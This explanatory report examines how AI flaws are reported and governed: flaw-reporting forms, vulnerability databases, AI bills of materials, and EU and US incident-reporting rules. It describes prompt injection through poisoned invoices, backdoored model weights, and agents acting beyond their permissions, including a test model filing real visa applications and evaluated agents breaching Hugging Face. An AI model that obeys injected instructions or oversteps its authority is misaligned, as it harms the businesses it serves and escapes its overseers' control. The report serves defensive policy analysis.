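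The software then produces a machine-readable file with a unique identifier and suggests recipients. If the report names a model, these include the model's developer and the relevant coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, and FLARE-AI delivers the report by email or through the recipients' software interfaces. It can also convert the report into the formats that CERT/CC and others use. By default it keeps no copy, and reporters who prefer to handle the report themselves can download the file without sending it to anyone. One submission could thus report a flaw in the invoice agent's model to the provider, CERT/CC and a public database.

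Security researchers tested prototypes of the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to changes. It is still unknown whether the form will lead people to report more flaws or recipients to deal with them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave those measurements to future research.

### Why the model's name is not enough

Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name, or leave other details to a free-text box. Longpre and colleagues give the example of "Claude", a name that covers several families of models, each with several versions. Some versions have an extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. People use Claude through Anthropic's website, its programming interface (API), or another company's product, such as the coding tool Cursor.

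These details affect what the provider has to test. A flaw in one version may be absent from the next. Reasoning at length may help a model detect a planted instruction that it would otherwise follow, or may lead it to follow the instruction. The access channel matters because a website and a third-party product usually have different system prompts and filters, and a provider that tests the model without them may miss the flaw. Location matters mainly for legal reasons, and developers asked for the reporter's country partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

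A good form can still produce a poor record. FLARE-AI's own sample report describes an attack that extracted part of a model's weights through OpenAI's API. The affected-system field groups ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's Playground together, and the version is given only as "GPT-3.5-Turbo". Only the free-text passages, such as the description, make clear that the attack needs API access with particular settings. A program that sorts reports by access channel would therefore miss a requirement that a human reader would find.

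### What the AI Vulnerability Database holds

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest thing to a CVE list for models. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance maintains it, and anyone can contribute. Each numbered entry is either a "vulnerability", which describes a general problem, or a "report", which documents a particular example, and one vulnerability can have several reports. AVID's classification covers ethics and performance as well as security, so a biased or inaccurate model can have an entry even if nobody has attacked it.

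The database is small, and most of its entries are old. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on its website, 13 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none since. It also found 10 reports, two of them from 2025. One of those two concerns a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The program rates the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. Somebody had pointed this out on Twitter in March 2022, and the program's model card already listed it as a known bias.

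AVID is more likely to be small because researchers gain little by filing with it than because models have few flaws. People are clearly willing to record AI's failures, since the AI Incident Database, which gathers news stories about harm, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, AVID was one of the four systems without arrangements for passing reports on to affected developers. Cattell and colleagues add that vendors have no way to rebut an entry. Still, a list for models has existed since 2022 and hardly anybody uses it, which should worry anyone who wants separate records.

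### The objection from volume

If people started using such a list, it might never stop growing. According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every model would have an open record from the day of its release. Each rewording of a successful prompt could also become a new entry. Many of these entries would fail NVIDIA's second test, since they would only restate a weakness that all models share.

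The people who would have to read the reports are already overloaded. In April 2026 NIST decided to limit its enrichment of CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores, weakness classes and product names. At the CVE Program's forum that July, survey responses pointed to triage, the work of checking and ranking reports, as the main bottleneck. Participants described backlogs and burnout. Some said that obviously worthless AI-written reports were becoming rarer, but this did not help much because wrong reports now looked as professional as correct ones.

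That evidence mostly concerns AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software, and it comes from people who chose to attend a forum on the subject. It indicates how little capacity is left, but not how many reports about models would arrive. Checking these reports would also be different. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are developing a tool that first tests whether the files and functions named in a bug report exist. That test would catch few bad reports about models, because any text can be a prompt. But a computer can automatically rerun a prompt 200 times, which is why Cattell and colleagues want every report to include samples that software can verify.

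Interpreting the results takes longer. The DEF CON judges needed legal experts for some reports, and for others they had to find out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. Agents that take actions should be easier to judge than chatbots, because judges can check what the agent did, such as whether the invoice agent changed the bank details.

A long list is easier to use if readers can tell which entries matter. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told the forum that deciding what to fix first depends on information beyond the CVE itself, such as whether attackers are using the vulnerability. Flaws in models are harder to rank because there is much less information about which ones attackers use and, if Spring and colleagues are right, most of them would have critical scores.

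### Classes, thresholds and duplicates

Grouping flaws by class, as some of the CERT/CC analysts wanted, is one way to keep the list short. A single entry could cover models that obey instructions hidden in the documents they read and list the evidence for each model, much as AVID attaches reports to a vulnerability. The general entry alone would not help a company choose a model for its invoice agent, but the evidence for each model would if models differ enough in how often they fail.

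Thresholds would keep out most reports based on a single prompt. The DEF CON trial suggests that people can learn to meet them, though the organisers had to run what was in effect a help desk. McGregor and colleagues would also have liked a reputation system, like the one Bugcrowd offers its commercial clients, to filter out people whose earlier reports were poor. But outsiders may have to pay for hundreds of runs to show that a flaw meets the threshold, and a very rare but very expensive failure, such as one huge misdirected payment, may never reach the required rate.

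Removing duplicates is the hardest of the three. FLARE-AI's identifiers should help when one report goes to several recipients, but not when two people independently report similar prompts. Longpre and colleagues consulted security researchers, who suggested comparing reports by meaning rather than exact wording. Even then, two similar prompts may exploit different weaknesses.

The CVE rules that Spring and colleagues examined sensibly gave two vulnerabilities one number when it was unclear whether they were independent, on the assumption that splitting a record later is easier than merging two. For models, this would mean keeping the prompts from both reports, rerunning them after every update, and splitting the record once an update stops only one report's prompts from working.

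## The case for an inventory of what an AI system contains

A record about a flaw in a model is useful only to people who know they depend on that model. A company may have bought its invoice agent from a vendor that never named the model inside, or its own developers may have built several agents on different models and kept no list. For ordinary software, a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in each product, so users can check whether they have a flawed one. Supporters of an SBOM for AI want to extend that list to models, datasets and other parts that ordinary SBOMs leave out.

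### The seven clusters

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, with help from the European Commission. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts 50 pieces of information, which it calls elements, into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself: who made it, when, with which tool, and how the listed components depend on one another |
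| System Level Properties | 9 | The whole system: its name, producer, version, components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and licence |
| Datasets Properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, content, source, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of hardware |
| Security Properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications, the producer's security policy, and a link to known vulnerabilities |
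| Key Performance Indicators | 2 | Security metrics, and operating figures such as uptime |

Seven of the 13 model elements identify the model: its name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash and hash algorithm. A program can look up the identifier in a database, and the hash is computed from the weights or another model file. The other six elements describe the model. One of them, the model description, covers known weaknesses and lineage, meaning the earlier model that developers used to make this one.

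The dataset elements apply to data used at any stage, including fine-tuning and evaluation. A name, an identifier and a hash identify each dataset. The provenance element records who collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, and how they generated any synthetic part. Other elements record whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material and whether it derives from another dataset.

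The last two clusters contain the security and performance information. A producer can list filters, access controls and defences against prompt injection under "Security controls". "Vulnerability referencing" links to a database of known vulnerabilities, and "Security metrics" is for test results.

The list of minimum elements is not compulsory, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the announcement by the French agency ANSSI, anticipates revisions as the technology changes. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, nevertheless expects the list to influence contracts and procurement, and notes that some elements overlap with the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

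The G7 elements supplement the minimum elements for all software, which CISA and its partners updated in July 2026. That general list now has 17 data fields, including a hash and a licence for every component. An SBOM should now also list a product's indirect dependencies at every depth, whereas the 2021 edition covered only direct ones. Every new version of the software should have a new SBOM. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. The update adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 list.

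### Finding a tampered model

Suppose a vendor sells three invoice agents. It runs the models itself, from open weights that its developers downloaded from a public repository. The repository's operators then discover that an intruder replaced one model file with a tampered copy, which stayed there for two days. The altered model behaves normally until an invoice contains a certain phrase, and then accepts whatever bank details come with it. If the vendor has an SBOM for AI for each product, it can take these steps:

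1. Its security team takes the model's identifier from the repository's warning and searches the inventories for it. Two products list the model.
2. The team compares hashes. Both products list the same name and version, but only one has the hash of the tampered file. The developers of the other had downloaded the genuine file a month earlier.
3. The team searches the lineage entries, in case somebody trained a new model from the tampered one. The third product contains such a model under another name. Further training changed its weights, so its hash matches nothing in the warning.
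4. The vendor withdraws both suspect agents and tells customers, through VEX statements, which products the problem affects.

The third step is the least reliable because the G7 list has no separate element for lineage. That information belongs in the model description, which may be free text that a program can't easily search.

A warning about a poisoned dataset would start a similar search through the dataset elements. The hash would help only if the developers had used the dataset unchanged. If they had removed duplicates or used only half of it, the hash would not match, and the search would depend on whether they had recorded where the data came from. For a faulty library, the general SBOM is enough, as it was for React.

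All of this depends on complete inventories. CISA expects SBOMs to shorten the response to a new vulnerability, and Morgan Lewis warns that companies without AI inventories may struggle to identify which of their systems a bad model or dataset has reached. Both claims are plausible, but neither is a measurement of time saved.

Inventories also face the least opposition in this case. NVIDIA, which objects to CVE numbers for models, includes tampered weights among the problems that supply-chain measures should handle.

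### How three formats link a vulnerability to a model

Programs can search an inventory only if it follows a standard format. Two formats are widely used: SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, which originated in the OWASP security community. Both now cover AI. SPDX (2024) includes models and datasets in the scope of version 3.0.1, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), which defines CycloneDX 1.7, includes machine-learning models.

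TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), a research design, is meant to improve on both. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older formats can't trace a vulnerability from the software that trains a model to the system that runs it. Suppose a bug in a training library lets an attacker alter the weights during training. The finished agent doesn't contain the library, so an SBOM of the agent alone would not list it. In TAIBOM, the training code has its own SBOM with CVE references. Signed links connect that code and the training data to the resulting weights, and the weights to the system that runs them. A program can follow these links from the CVE to every agent that uses the weights.

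Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks and rate their own design higher on each. They find that, when used to trace CVEs, the older formats link a vulnerability to a package but not to training or to the finished model. The current SPDX and CycloneDX specifications only partly support this finding.

SPDX describes a vulnerability separately from what it affects, so users can link one vulnerability to many pieces of software. They can also link it to a model if tools treat the model as software, and OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, a draft of the standard, bases its entry for models on the ordinary software profile. SPDX now also has a dataset profile for recording where data came from and how people collected and processed it, so TAIBOM's complaint that SPDX treats datasets as generic files is out of date.

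CycloneDX has component types for models and data, and its vulnerability entries can point to any component or service and identify the affected versions. Ecma International's *Overview* also describes an optional "formulation" section, which can record how developers trained a model. A careful supplier could therefore record most of the path that TAIBOM traces.

| Format | How a model appears | How a vulnerability reaches it | Record of training |
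|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0 | As an AI package | A relationship links the vulnerability to one or more items | AI and dataset profiles |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | As a component of type "machine-learning-model" | The entry names the component or service and the affected versions | Optional "formulation" section |
| TAIBOM | As weights tied to data, code and settings | Through the SBOM of the training or running code, then along signed links | Signed links from data and code to weights |

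TAIBOM's remaining advantage is that signed links are part of its design, so they don't depend on how thorough a supplier chooses to be. But the older formats may be better for a flaw in a model's behaviour. TAIBOM attaches CVE references to code, and an invoice agent that obeys a stranger's email may have no faulty code to attach one to. In CycloneDX, a supplier could attach the flaw directly to the model.

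The supplier wouldn't need a CVE number to do this, because CycloneDX also accepts previously unknown vulnerabilities. But if two suppliers describe the same flaw in their own words, a customer's software can't match the entries. Cattell and colleagues proposed separate records for models, which could supply shared identifiers.

TAIBOM is also weaker against poisoned data than its comparison suggests. A signed hash shows whether a dataset has changed since its owner signed it, so a dataset poisoned before signing will pass the check. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't mean secure. They leave to future work how to withdraw a signature once someone finds that a component is bad, which is a serious gap in a design meant for tracing bad components.

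### A model with no file to hash

The company in the original invoice example rents its model over the internet and never receives the weights. In that case, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells the inventory's author to enter the hash as unknown. The author can still list the provider, the model's name, any version number the provider discloses, and the interface the agent uses to reach the model. If somebody reports a problem with that model, the company will at least know to ask the provider. But the entry will be wrong if the provider swaps the model without notice.

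The formats are adapting to hosted services. CycloneDX can list an outside interface as a service, along with the data that flows to and from it. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presented a release candidate with a new profile for services, because lists of packages are not enough for cloud software. The next candidate was planned to include use cases for AI agent security. These additions give customers a better place to record what they know about the model, but the provider still has to supply the facts.

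*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a report for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, suggests a more flexible field than the hash. This "integrity reference" may be a hash or any equivalent mechanism that uniquely identifies a version of a model. A provider could perhaps satisfy it with a signed release number that changes whenever the weights do, without handing over the weights. Customers couldn't verify the number themselves, but they might have a legal remedy if it were false, since the report notes that a product that deviates from its inventory may breach the contract.

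Training data is harder to inventory because many of the largest commercial providers treat it as a trade secret, so the fields for its origin will often be blank for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and have suppliers mark the gaps as "known unknowns", hoping that buyers will press for answers. CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information would help buyers direct that pressure. A customer that has no hash for a hosted model can only enter "unknown", but the provider would have to enter "withheld", and CISA allows buyers to treat an SBOM as incomplete if it withholds essential data. This does little for a buyer if every leading provider withholds the same information.

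### What a list of parts leaves out

Two companies can have the same inventory and different risks, for instance if only one of them phones suppliers before accepting new bank details. The G7 list allows producers to record that phone call, since "Security controls" includes administrative measures. It also includes access controls, which could cover the agent's permission to edit records. But producers may describe these things however they like, so a program that compares two inventories may not detect that only one of the agents can change bank details on its own.

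No G7 element mentions the system prompt. A producer could include it anyway, because CISA's general rules allow an SBOM to list configuration files that matter for security. Each new version needs a new SBOM, but an administrator who edits the prompt or grants the agent another permission may not think of this as releasing a new version, so the SBOM may go out of date.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including a system's level of autonomy in its list of elements, which could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do. It left autonomy out, partly because jurisdictions may handle it differently, for instance through safety requirements. This is a significant omission for an agent that makes payments. The list mentions tokenizers, but whether such an agent can send money without approval may matter more than which tokenizer its model uses.

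Friedman and Leiserson accept that an inventory can show what a system is built from but "cannot fully capture the state or behavior" of that system at a given moment. Agents make this harder because a system may create an agent for one task, give it a user's authority, connect it to outside tools and then delete it. Techniques for monitoring such systems exist, but Friedman and Leiserson consider them too immature to require of everyone.

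This limits what an inventory can do about prompt injection. An inventory shows whether a company has a given component. If the flaw is in one tampered file, that is enough to separate the companies at risk from the rest. But if every language model sometimes follows instructions in the documents it reads, every company that uses one is at risk, and searching inventories won't narrow the list. An inventory is useful for model-level flaws to the extent that some models have them and others don't.

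### Supply and demand

Few suppliers will produce inventories while nobody agrees on what belongs in them, and Friedman and Leiserson think the G7 list has not settled this. In the US government's earlier work on SBOMs, which Friedman led, "minimum elements" were required in every SBOM, whereas the G7 elements are optional. Some G7 elements, including "Security controls", are also so open-ended that two organisations would probably fill them in differently. Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models, on top of a full SBOM. One field records model lineage, which would have helped in the search for the tampered model.

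They want model developers, cloud providers, customers and government agencies to agree on the minimum an inventory must list. Their sample legislation gives an official 540 days to finalise that list. Within another 180 days, the official would have to ensure that procurement rules are updated to require such inventories in contracts for AI systems.

Buyers and regulators could now require suppliers to keep an internal inventory, in any format, and use it to answer questions about new risks. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components inside it. Friedman and Leiserson's sample contract clause goes further, covering models, datasets, tools and services that a supplier has built into a system or configured as part of it. For the invoice agent, the clause would cover the mailbox connector and the payment tool,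 but it doesn't mention system prompts or permissions.

Friedman and Leiserson warn that talks about a standard could drag on if no buyer is waiting for the result, and that if governments demand inventories before there is a standard, suppliers will face a different form from each customer. If suppliers only have to keep records internally, customers must take their word that the records exist and are adequate. Friedman and Leiserson therefore propose a phased timetable that ends with a requirement to share the inventory.

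American experience with SBOMs suggests that the last phase will be the hardest. As Morgan Lewis recounts, makers of internet-connected medical devices must include an SBOM when they apply for approval, and the regulator may refuse the application if the SBOM is deficient. But the Commerce Department dropped a plan to make importers and manufacturers file SBOMs for connected vehicles, after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Importers and manufacturers now certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep records to show on request. A similar compromise for AI would let a regulator investigate after a tampered model was discovered, but a company that had bought an agent would still have to wait for its vendor to tell it whether the agent contained that model.

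### Whether an attack success rate would fit

An attack success rate fits best under the G7 element "Security metrics", which covers benchmarks of how well a model, or the whole system, resists manipulation by outsiders. The rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a stated test. The tester who got the invoice agent to change bank details in six of 200 attempts could enter 3% there. The "Vulnerability referencing" element might then link to a fuller account of the weakness. Friedman and Leiserson's shorter list has no field for this figure, although its references to supporting documents may include evaluation reports.

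A 3% attack success rate could mislead on its own, because the G7 element doesn't require any details of the test. One supplier might get that figure by testing its agent with 200 crude emails, and another by having experts rewrite each message after it failed. The second supplier's agent would probably be much safer, but the two inventories would look the same.

CycloneDX is more structured. According to MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Component::PerformanceMetric*, the documentation of a programming library for the format, a metric can have a type, a value, a "slice" (the part of the data it covers) and a confidence interval. The invoice test could appear as an attack success rate of 3% for poisoned emails, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 6%. The metric still has no dedicated fields for the attacker's skill or the number of tries.

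The placement of these fields is also a problem. They belong to the model card, and HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, the documentation of another library, specifies that only a machine-learning model may have one. The 3% came from a test of a particular agent, with its own prompt, tools and filters, but the inventory would list it as a property of the model. Another company could then copy the figure into the inventory of an agent with no filter. The G7 element avoids this mistake because it can describe the whole system. A supplier could do the same with CycloneDX's extension points, though other companies' software might not recognise the added fields.

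An inventory that follows the G7 list can include an attack success rate, but for now a person would have to read the test report before relying on the rate. The rate can also go out of date even if the inventory doesn't change.

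## The case for compulsory reports when an AI system causes harm

The main argument for making harm the trigger for a report is that harm is easier to recognise than a weakness in a language model. CVE records, records about models and inventories all work best when somebody can describe a weakness before it does damage, but with a language model, people may never agree on the description. When a payment is stolen, the supplier hasn't received its money and the bank can see which account received it. The company can report the theft before anyone settles whether the fault lay in the model, the system prompt or the missing confirmation step.

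A harm trigger also avoids two difficulties of the other approaches. Testers can disagree about whether six successes in 200 attempts is too many, but once an agent has changed bank details and a theft has followed, the incident is reportable whatever the success rate. A harm trigger also covers agents that companies build for their own use, which can't get CVE numbers.

Supporters want reporting to be compulsory because companies gain little by doing it voluntarily. Contributors have added hardly anything to the AI Vulnerability Database since 2023, and a company whose agent gave away its money has more reason than a researcher to keep the incident quiet. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits, and that governments are demanding change.

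### Four harms and a causal link

The EU's AI Act contains such a duty. Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is "serious" if it causes at least one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

1. A person's death, or serious harm to a person's health.
2. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
3. A breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
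4. Serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident" itself. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which the European Commission issued in September 2025, interprets the term broadly. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, and it also counts a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. An invoice agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email would easily qualify.

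Almost everything therefore depends on the harm and its cause. Under the draft, an incident is causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in its concrete form without it. Indirect causes count too. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the misreading has caused the injury. Similarly, suppose the invoice agent alters a supplier's record and the money leaves three weeks later, through payment software that works perfectly. The agent's edit is still a cause, whether or not anyone can explain why the model obeyed the email, because the supplier would have received the money without it.

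Someone has to find out that the agent made the edit, rather than a clerk or an intruder with a stolen password. The law makes this easier by accepting a reasonable likelihood instead of proof. The draft also excludes harm caused by users' errors or unexpected use. That exclusion probably wouldn't cover a poisoned invoice, because the accounts department was using the agent as intended and the attacker was not a user.

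### Fifteen days, ten days, two days

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* puts the duty to report on the provider of a high-risk AI system, a category that the Act defines by use. The provider must report immediately after establishing the causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, to the authority that supervises the market in the country where the incident occurred. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

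| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |

A provider must report a death even if it only suspects a causal link to the AI system. If it can't complete its analysis in time, it may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

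These limits can allow a long delay when the harm is discovered late. Suppose a supplier waits 30 days before asking why it hasn't received its money. The company then learns of the theft and has up to 15 more days to report it, so the authority may first hear of it 45 days after the payment. An attacker could have sent the same email to hundreds of other companies by then.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of such alterations. The rule is sensible for AI agents because their failures are hard to reproduce once the model has changed. But a company that rents its model can preserve only its own part of the evidence,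 such as the system prompt, the logs and the offending email. The model's provider could replace the model the next day without knowing about the theft.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. The Commission could then notice, for example, that companies in Lyon and Gdansk have lost money in the same way, but only if both reports describe the agent in enough detail to compare the two incidents.

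### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force six days before that date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Since Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, it seems to have little practical effect before December 2027, whatever its formal start date.

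The duties for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the invoice agent, were not delayed. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission had gained powers on 2 August to enforce them. They include a separate duty to report incidents.

### Whether a misdirected payment is serious harm to property

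An ordinary invoice agent would probably fall outside Article 73 even after the new dates, because the Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. The company could lose any amount without having to report it under this article. The Act does list deciding on benefit claims for a public authority. Suppose an agent that does this also pays the benefits, and a forged letter leads it to send a claimant's money to a thief. Would that count as serious harm to property?

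The draft guidance seems to have been written with physical objects in mind. It treats damage as serious if it impairs the property's substance or usability so much that the property no longer serves its purpose. The cost of repair and the loss of value are not decisive, but should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. These criteria are a poor fit for stolen money, which has no purchase price and is still usable by the thief.

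Other parts of the draft fit better. Assessors should consider whether the loss affects somebody's livelihood and whether it is permanent, and a footnote adds that the seriousness of a harm generally depends partly on its monetary value. By these criteria, a claimant who can't pay the rent because the money is gone has a strong case, while a large company that loses €50,000 and recovers it from the bank a week later has a weak one. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about many thefts between these extremes, and the draft doesn't give a sum that would settle the matter.

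The claimant might instead rely on the third harm, a breach of fundamental rights. However, the Commission wants only significant interference on a large scale to be reportable, arguing that this would filter out reports that require no action. Under that reading, an incident in which an agent stopped payments to everybody with a foreign-sounding name would have to be reported, but a single misdirected payment would not.

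Altered records raise a similar problem. The draft lists the loss or corruption of essential records, including financial transactions, as a sign of irreversible disruption if nobody can reliably restore them. But it lists this under critical infrastructure, and a company with backups can quickly restore a supplier's old bank details.

Article 73 also exempts a provider from reporting anything except breaches of fundamental rights if its system has a listed high-risk use and it already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Because financial rules cover lost money, some financial businesses may never have to report it under the AI Act.

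The harm trigger has replaced a dispute about what counts as a flaw with one about what counts as serious harm. That is still an improvement, because a regulator could define serious harm by setting a monetary threshold, whereas no official can settle by decree what counts as a flaw.

### The providers of the largest models

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The duty applies whether or not the system that caused the harm was high-risk. If a theft through the invoice agent counts as serious harm to property, it could therefore fall under this duty even though Article 73 does not cover it.

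The Commission has published a template for these reports. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which providers may sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. It has the same limits of two, ten and 15 days, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. The provider should describe the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, its response and, as far as it can, the root cause. It should also report any related patterns it has noticed, for example in data on near misses.

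This duty applies to the party that can retrain the model, whereas Article 73 often won't. But the model's provider may not know about the theft, because it saw only a request to process some text and then a request to call a tool, both of which looked normal. It relies on the company that lost the money to contact it, and that company may blame its own missing confirmation step and never mention the model.

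### California and New York

American state laws cover fewer developers and set a much higher bar. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power that went into training them. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

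1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

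Only the last of these can require a report before anyone has suffered harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If the invoice agent sent a thief $80,000, it would have to make more than 12,000 such payments in the same incident to reach $1 billion.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, respond to the Act by calling for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. They point out that University of Toronto researchers have shown that AI models anyone can run on their own computer could power a worm, a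 program that spreads from one device to the next. Many of the agent tools already in use are for finance and business operations, and a law aimed at a few large developers will miss most of the companies that run them.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. This is understandable given the wording of the state's law, SB 53, since a breach of a company's computers normally injures nobody. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) sees deep flaws in both the laboratories' security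 practices and government oversight of AI.

### Incidents defined by uninstructed action

Federal pressure on developers has so far come without a statute. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

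The White House's task force on AI then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). US agencies now use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The three practices in the reporting stage are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

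The agencies' central term is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. They give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the operator's organisation. The visa applications probably count, although they did no apparent harm and a European or Californian regulator would not have been entitled to a report about them.

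However, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act. A footnote explains that an action resulting from prompt injection counts as instructed, so the agencies do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The theft through the poisoned invoice is therefore not one. The table compares it with three other cases, the first two of them invented:

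| Event | Serious incident under the EU AI Act? | Control incident under the US practices? |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned invoice makes the agent redirect a payment | Only if the harm to property is serious | No, because an adversary instructed it |
| The agent raises its own payment limit to clear a backlog, and no money is lost | No | Yes, if the action is significant |
| The agent misreads a reminder and pays a large invoice twice | Only if the harm to property is serious | Perhaps, if it broke a rule its operator had set |
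| A model in testing files visa applications on a live website | No apparent harm of the four kinds | Probably |

There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or information is the target. Security teams already have procedures for cybersecurity incidents, and the poisoned invoice seems to be one, since the attacker corrupted a record without authority. An agent that exceeds its limits with no attacker involved is a newer problem, and putting both in one category would make it harder to see how often agents do this.

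A definition based on cause is difficult to apply because an organisation must know the cause before it can classify the event. When a company discovers that its agent has changed a supplier's bank details, it may not yet know whether a hidden instruction was involved, and it may never find out if the malicious text was in an attachment that the mailbox has since deleted. A definition based on harm would let the company report first and investigate afterwards. One incident could also be of both kinds, for instance if injected text told the agent to change a record and the agent then deleted its log without being told to.

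The US National Security Agency's press release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). Anybody who read only the release would count the poisoned invoice as a control incident, because the accounts department didn't intend to pay a thief. The release also mentions real-world impacts, which the full definition does not require. A company deciding whether to notify the government should therefore use the definition in the practices themselves.

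### The objection that harm comes too late

The first aim in the Commission's draft guidance is an early warning system, and requiring reports only after serious harm serves that aim poorly. Suppose a clerk reviews every change the invoice agent proposes and catches nine out of ten of the fraudulent ones. If the attempts are independent, there will be nine near misses on average before the first theft. A regulator that receives reports only of serious harm won't hear about the near misses, or about the theft if it is too small to count as serious.

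Experience with more powerful agents supports the same conclusion. GovAI observes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies and the firms their agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. Matias and Zhang add that after the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A duty to report would not have helped while those developers were unaware of the incidents, so they would also have needed a duty to look for them.

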